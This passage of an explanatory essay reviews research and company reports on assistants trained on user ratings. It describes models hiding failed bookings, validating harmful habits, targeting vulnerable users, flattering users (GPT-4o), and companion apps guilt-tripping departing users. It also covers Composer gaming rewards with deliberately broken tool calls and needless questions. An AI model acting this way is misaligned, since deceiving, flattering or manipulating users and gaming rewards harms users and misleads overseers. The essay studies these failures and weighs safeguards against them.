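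| Change which users remain | Annoy careful readers until they leave, and keep the people who skim |

These patterns can arise without anyone intending them, because training reinforces whatever kind of reply tends to come before a good reaction. Some already appear in lists of manipulative design. For example, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes a category for chatbot outputs that steer people towards longer, repeated or unintended use.

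The last route can lower the complaint rate without changing how anyone feels. If 120 of 1,000 users complain and half of those 120 then leave for good, the rate falls from 12% to 6.4% (60 out of 940). A company that also counted departures could notice this, but only if it connected the two figures.

### Why the incentive exists

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with causal diagrams. A diagram for an assistant that books hotels, for example, would have two chains of arrows. One would run from the assistant's actions to whether the user has a room, then to the user's rating, and then to the reward that training maximises. The other would run from the assistant's actions to what the user believes about the room, and then to the same rating and reward. The designers want the assistant to earn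 its reward by getting the room, but it can also earn it by changing the user's belief.

Their rule is that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its decision to its reward. The user's belief lies on such a path, but the incentive still may not exist. For example, if the user phones the hotel before rating the assistant, the assistant gains nothing from having given them a false belief.

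In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a simple agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks until the agent walks past its user, who corrects it. An agent that plans using its current reward function and foresees the correction will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. They suggest designs that stop the agent from gaining reward by influencing the user's feedback. For example, designers could reward the system according to the feedback a fixed, harmless program would have received in its place. Applying this to a chatbot would require estimating ratings that no user gave.

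Changing the training method can also lead models to act on an incentive they previously ignored. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The researchers built a small prediction task in which a bad guess now makes later guesses easier. Models did not learn to make bad guesses for this purpose under ordinary training. They often did when the researchers added a method that trains several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

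Similarly, a product team that releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the fewest complaints may select one that drives away critical users, even if no version was trained to do so. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the models between separate copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tasks but not in their simulation of news recommendation.

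### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

Their training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). Direct preference optimisation, the method in the *DRIFT* experiments, needs a better and a worse reply to the same request. KTO needs only single replies with a label of good or bad, which suits thumbs ratings because users seldom see two replies. In simplified form, it adjusts the model to reduce

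loss for a liked reply = 1 − σ(β · (r − z))

loss for a disliked reply = 1 − σ(β · (z − r))

r is log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which measures how much more likely the reply y has become than under the frozen copy, and the baseline z reflects how far the model has moved from that copy overall. The other symbols mean the same as in the *DRIFT* formula. If r and z are both 0, both losses are 0.5. With β = 1 and z still 0, making a liked reply twice as likely lowers its loss to 0.33, and so does making a disliked reply half as likely. The name refers to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The formula doesn't take into account why the user liked the reply.

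Williams and colleagues repeated this in rounds. The model held a batch of conversations, and another AI model played the users and scored the replies from 1 to 10. The best-scoring sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these, used the new model for the next batch, and continued until the scores stopped rising. They ran the experiment in four settings.

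| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A destructive habit and a wish for approval | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Hide that the booking had failed, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A question that revealed the user's own views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

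The original model had behaved acceptably in almost all of these conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

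The booking setting is the clearest case of preventing a complaint. In one conversation, a user wanted three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The assistant called its booking tool, which returned a database error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned such errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Raising doubts could prevent a complaint because a user who decided to stay home would no longer want the tickets.

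The broken tool was a failure of ability, and a better tool would have fixed it. But the assistant hid the error even though it was able to report it, since it could see the error message and had reported such errors before training.

### Targeting the few who reward it

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who preferred sound advice. The model saw notes on each user, which suggested that the vulnerable ones were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. This earns the highest reward because each group gets the replies it rates well.

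When the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by favourite colour, and it learned faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

Targeting makes the problem hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The researchers also ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Scores often hardly changed even in models trained entirely on vulnerable users, and models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

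Newer tests may do better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in the beliefs and behaviour of real participants in the US, the UK and India. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most on one task weren't the ones that manipulated most on another. A company would therefore have to test its assistant on conversations like its training conversations, as Williams and colleagues also recommend.

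The researchers tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, sometimes above their level before any training, so a developer could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

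The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings but backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and talked users out of booking instead. The filter's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding errors as deception, but it often missed this subtler steering. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

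The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, though, it wrote that its reason for validating a drug user's beliefs was "to keep him coming back to therapy". This is weak evidence of a plan, because the researchers' prompt pressed the model hard for motives, and written reasoning may not reflect what determines a reply.

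### How far simulated users can be trusted

No real person rated any of these conversations. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings would have been expensive, and in these settings possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human evaluations taught models to mislead the evaluators. Williams and colleagues argue that fooling a paid evaluator should be harder than fooling a user, because the model knows nothing about the evaluator.

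Simulated users may also be too easy to fool. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that they are often too compliant and too alike. A lie that satisfied every simulated customer would fail with a real customer who asked for a confirmation number.

A more serious objection is that the researchers designed the feedback so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. The booking tool nearly always failed, and in the advice setting users who took the harmful step had a good experience. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They also point to the 2% result, since at least a few real users plausibly reward bad advice. That argument works for the therapy setting, where they tested it. It isn't needed for the booking setting, because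 even sensible users can't see a hidden error. In that setting, it matters whether users give their rating before or after they discover the truth.

The model was small even for 2024, but Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned the harmful behaviour, as did Llama when it was instead trained only to imitate the best-rated conversations. However, training over conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't clearly make the behaviour worse, so these experiments give little evidence about slower kinds of manipulation.

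### Later experiments

Larger models are safer in some settings and worse in others. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, where half the users were vulnerable. They measured how much more harmful the replies to vulnerable users were than the replies to others. As model size increased, this gap shrank in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84) but grew in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings.

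To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy setting. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. When they also described vulnerable users openly and removed differences in writing style, larger models were safer than smaller ones. They conclude that larger models respond better to open signs that caution is needed, but are also better at noticing from a person's writing style that they want approval.

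The training method compares several replies to the same request, so it can reinforce only what the model already tends to say. Safety training therefore gave some protection, and two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Even so, one 4-billion-parameter model treated both groups alike for half of the training and then became more exploitative than the smallest models.

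In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model couldn't tell which users wanted this. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault.

The original model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had judged at fault. This share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of approval-seekers among the training users, and didn't rise without them. The model could still distinguish posters at fault from the others as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking it to be honest didn't measurably reduce the increase, which was 11 points for posters at fault who asked to hear if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made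 no request.

When Zhang and colleagues showed the model what each user wanted during training, it targeted those who wanted approval and sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault. Williams and colleagues had found a hint of the same contrast. When vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, their model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of the others. An assistant with memory of its users may therefore concentrate the harm on a few, while one without it spreads the harm to people who never wanted flattery.

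The most direct example of signal suppression comes from Slingshot AI, the company that makes the mental health chatbot Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests of ways to improve Ash. In simulated conversations, a program generated several possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to make the user agree. Choosing replies this way had the following effects compared with choosing at random.

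| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| User messages expressing agreement | +7.3 points |
| Complaints | −0.3 points |
| Signs of disengagement | −0.8 points |
| Signs of distress | −1.8 points |
| Signs of insight | −0.5 points |
| Length of user messages | −2.9 words |

A company that tracked complaints, disengagement and distress would have seen all three fall. But Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in distress to users revealing less about themselves. This is an inference, since nobody can ask a simulated user how they feel, but another of their tests supports it. Signs of distress rose by 2.4 points when the program chose replies that drew longer messages.

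In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a Llama model with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time. Further training on rewards that favoured the business produced no clear increase, though the estimates rose by up to 8 percentage points. Training the model on examples chosen for honesty reduced the rate to 40%.

### Penalties, mixed signals and later ratings

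If agreement earns too much reward, developers could subtract a penalty for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this as fairly straightforward if agreement can be detected reliably, but says it is harder to know whether the penalty would sacrifice other benefits of training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties and got different results from otherwise identical training runs. In one run, the model sided even more often with people who had asked for honesty.

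Zhu and colleagues combined 26 signals into one score, so that a reply couldn't score well just by producing agreement. In simulation, training on this score increased appreciation and positive feelings without a clear change in distress. But signs of disengagement, which lowered a reply's score, rose in these simulations in every model trained with the methods that otherwise worked best. In a later live test, a model trained on the score brought more real users back, though users may return out of habit as well as because the chatbot helps them.

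A different remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. Some customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, and others after a simulation had shown them how their purchase turned out. One model trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets had 8K screens, while the model trained on later ratings said that none of the sets did.

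Two hundred real people then shopped with help from the two kinds of model. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

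This partly answers the objection about simulated users. Real people gave the misleading assistant about the same first rating as the honest one, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. However, the purchases were imaginary and the assistants' answers were written in advance. People spending their own money might have checked more carefully.

Later ratings also need an outcome that the user can observe, and a flawed summary can get a good rating by luck. If the security review happens to clear, "Ship on Friday" is right, and Dana will rate the summary well even though it left out the condition. She would have to rate the summaries of many meetings before the ones that went wrong revealed the fault.

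## Reports from products tuned on user reactions

Most of these experiments used simulated users, but companies with popular assistants train on real users' reactions, and several have described the results. Because the companies choose what to publish, their reports can't show how common failures are, but they include details of how some failures arose and who noticed them.

### A new coding model every five hours

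Cursor, which makes the coding tool most programmers in METR's first trial kept using, also trains its own coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained how in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward and less likely to repeat those that earned a low one. Composer's rewards are based on how people behave when they use it in their daily work.

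Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the new version, then releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users are nearly always reacting to the same version that Cursor is training. Older reactions would concern a model that behaved differently, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on them would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

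Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in randomised experiments on users (A/B tests). Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. If these changes are relative, a 20% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 19.4%. Cursor gives no margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the fall in dissatisfaction.

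Jackson and colleagues also describe how Composer learned to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. Composer has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the failure would not count against it.

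Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. Trying is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because the example is discarded. Training can't directly reinforce a broken call that has been discarded, but it does make failed attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the responses that are never punished become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call is now worth −1, so trying is better even with a poor chance of success.

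The other problem came from basing part of the reward on the edits Composer made. A clarifying question involves no edit, so it could not be penalised, and Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Sometimes that is what the user needs, as when a request is vague. But under Cursor's reward, asking never stopped being the safer choice, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not say exactly how. One possible fix is to penalise questions too. With a penalty of 0.2 per question in the example above, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing only when the chance of a successful edit was below 40%.

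Avoiding risky edits can also raise the share of edits that users keep. Suppose Composer gets 60 easy tasks, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 40 hard ones, where they keep 40%. Users keep 70 of 100 edits. If Composer asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard tasks, users keep 62 of 80. The share rises from 70% to 77.5%, but users keep eight fewer edits.

Giving no reward for doing nothing isn't always a mistake. Cursor did so on purpose when it trained Tab, a model that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

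expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many as before and had fewer bad ones to read. Showing no suggestion barely inconveniences a programmer, who can carry on typing, but someone who has asked Composer for an edit would still be waiting for it.

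GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that concentrating on the acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple code suggestions, so the company also began to optimise for how many accepted characters programmers kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then wrote too much, padding its code with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

### How hard real users are to fool

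Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating when real people supply the reward. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward effectively alerts developers to a problem.

Cursor's later work shows how easily a model can cheat when there is no user. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a working program. In one task, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed code by decompiling a finished program. Both shortcuts helped it pass the tests, and Cursor discovered them with monitoring tools.

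But the argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: the reward has to capture what users want. If it does, a higher reward means a better model almost by definition, but this condition is assumed, and it is what most needs checking. Users faced with broken tool calls were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was throwing those examples away. For the unnecessary questions, the company credits its monitoring rather than complaints. Users' displeasure can reveal a fault only if the company records it and somebody works out what caused it.

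Users also can't react to a fault they haven't seen, like the hidden booking errors in the experiments with simulated users. Cursor typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough for a programmer to find that the code doesn't run, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge finished work. But a single verdict on a long job makes it harder to tell which step was wrong. Cursor says that one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, it therefore inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. A person or another program must first find the mistake.

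Users can also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can score better by leading people to send it requests it already handles well. For example, if Composer kept answering difficult requests with questions, programmers might start doing the difficult work themselves and give it only the easy tasks. Its results would improve even if it got no better at either kind of task. Ignoring the early part of an experiment can help when users are still getting used to a new model, but the paper warns that doing so may make this distortion larger. Some adaptation is still necessary, because users have to discover what a new model can do before an experiment can measure the benefit.

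Real users are therefore a better check than a benchmark on faults they notice quickly, such as code that crashes. They offer much less protection against faults that are hidden, slow to appear, or enjoyable.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, or "love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

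Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers labelled every reply without one as a negative example, even though most people who get a good answer don't react. Hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, and users often gave them at the end of a chat. The trained predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down correct refusals.

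During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each request and learned from the one that scored highest. Han and colleagues also trained it for helpfulness and safety, which were scored by models based on expert ratings. They made three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts received, and tested each version on at least a million requests from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
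|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the other, though the margin of error for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. People were reacting warmly to the end of a pleasant chat, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said "bye" repeatedly when a message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

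The goodbyes were easy to notice, but they probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. Per million messages, the high-weight version produced 20,800 more containing "bye" and received 280 more hearts. If each of those messages had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers also found. Removing every unnecessary goodbye would leave most of the effect, and a cheerful tone is harder to classify as a fault. Some users surely prefer it, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

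Han and colleagues suggest that future work should reward a model for hearts only when its reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In their own training, each goal had a separate set of requests, so nothing checked whether a reply that earned hearts was also helpful, and an early goodbye could be rewarded. Under the proposed constraint, "bye" would still be a good reply to somebody who was leaving but would earn nothing in reply to a greeting. The researchers haven't tested this. It would also depend on a helpfulness score that can detect the problem, and a fluent but inaccurate answer might still score highly.

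### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

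A small change in the weight given to users' thumbs ratings can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 1 point, while the thumbs ratings favour the flattering reply by 3. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

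OpenAI's standard tests and A/B tests both looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one of several candidates in the A/B tests, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

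The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. In its own account, the company acknowledges that it put positive signals from users ahead of the testers' unease, and calls this "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

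Complaints began as soon as everyone had the ChatGPT update. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The complaints are consistent with the A/B tests, which measured what users liked on average. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only one in a thousand hated the change, that would be half a million people, enough to post a great many complaints online.

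In response to the complaints, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version, from late March, on Monday. That version was less flattering, but still too flattering according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Thumbs ratings failed as a reward, and users' preferences and daily returns both failed as checks on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help if users tire of flattery. But daily return already measures more than the reaction to a single reply, and it favoured HH too, perhaps partly because habit also brings people back.

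The users at greatest risk may have looked like the most satisfied ones. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who spent many hours every day talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, and who would therefore look like successes on a measure of daily return. The reporting can't show how many of these crises a less agreeable model would have prevented, or how much training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

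After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned a trial phase for volunteers. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, said OpenAI had changed how it used feedback but gave no details. It also said the company didn't judge success by time spent, but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

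That month OpenAI also released GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and challenged delusional thinking. A team of Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Complaints in April had exposed a real fault, but now some users were objecting to a change that made the chatbot safer, so OpenAI couldn't determine from the number of complaints alone which way to adjust it.

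### Replies that delay a goodbye

Meta's chatbot learned to end conversations too early. Some companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, instead prolong the conversation when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of these apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". None of the 1,200 farewells came from an ordinary customer, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

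Two of the researchers classified each app's reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back by the arm.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

An early version of the paper reported an overall rate of 43%, while the later one reports 37.4%. The later figure is the average for the five apps that produced any manipulative replies. Including Flourish, which produced none, would lower it to 31%. Excluding both Flourish and Chai gives 43.4%, so the early version may have left out Chai, though this is a guess.

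De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people talk to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random, and each person could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

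| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's best-known result, that manipulation increases engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, comes from the messages in this experiment, not from the commercial apps. More engagement also doesn't mean that people enjoyed themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. A usage count would still include replies such as "You can't stop me" as engagement.

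The most effective reply, a promise of one more thing to say, didn't measurably increase people's intention to quit. A company that chose its replies by counting either further messages or intended departures would have no reason to avoid it. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting this tactic. Participants who read the exchange rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't seem to regard it as a reason to leave. The cruder replies did raise the intention to quit, but reading about one exchange in an imaginary app is a weak test of whether real users would leave.

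These results don't show that any app learned its replies from data on which users stayed. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, from developers' instructions or as a side effect of something else. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have made possessive ones on purpose. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which fits the idea that business incentives matter. But PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, and among the five apps other than Flourish, they had the two highest rates and the lowest. A better test would compare the same characters before and after an app trained its model on retention.

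### Comparing the safeguards

These cases suggest four safeguards for companies that train on user reactions.

| Safeguard | Problem it can reveal or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some signals out of training | A rise in the trained signal without a matching benefit | Faults that none of the signals record |
| Count discarded cases as failures | An escape from penalties, such as broken tool calls | Bad replies that users like |
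| Monitor how often behaviours occur | A sudden change, such as fewer edits or more goodbyes | Behaviours nobody thought to count |
| Let expert reviewers block a release | An unexpected change, such as GPT-4o's flattery | Rare harms, and faults the reviewers also like |

The makers of Dana's meeting summariser could train it on whether people keep using it, and keep the number of missing conditions out of training as a separate check. If use rose and more conditions went missing, they would know the training had gone wrong. Han and colleagues suggest using their predictor of hearts both to train new models and to screen them, alongside other checks. The predictor would be almost useless for screening a model trained to earn hearts, because the training would already have raised that model's score.

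A signal can also lose its independence without being used in training. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 1,750 choices a year. If it always keeps the version with the best score on the reserved check, it gradually selects for whatever raises that score. Using the check only to reject bad versions reduces this pressure, though some remains.

A company can easily count discarded cases as failures when it knows they are failures, as Cursor did with broken calls. Silent departures are harder to classify because some users leave after getting what they needed, which is known as good abandonment. A company could have people judge a random sample of these departures and use the results to decide how to treat the rest.

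Monitoring suits rapid releases because a program can count edits, questions or goodbyes in every version. These counts can also reveal changes that people overlook. Han and colleagues saw no visible gaming of the reward in their moderate version, yet its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Somebody still has to decide what level of each behavior is acceptable, since a coding agent that never asks a question isn't ideal either. At OpenAI, nobody was measuring sycophancy before releases.

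Only human testers noticed the problem with GPT-4o before its release, and they couldn't stop the release. Human review takes time, which limits how often a company can use it. OpenAI's experts could reasonably test each of the five major updates made to GPT-4o in about a year, but they couldn't test five versions a day. Cursor could reserve human review for versions in which some monitored behaviour had changed sharply, although a gradual change might never trigger a review.

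The power to block a release also has a commercial downside. Blocking HH because of a feeling that the testers couldn't yet support with a number would have meant giving up a version that users preferred and returned to more often.
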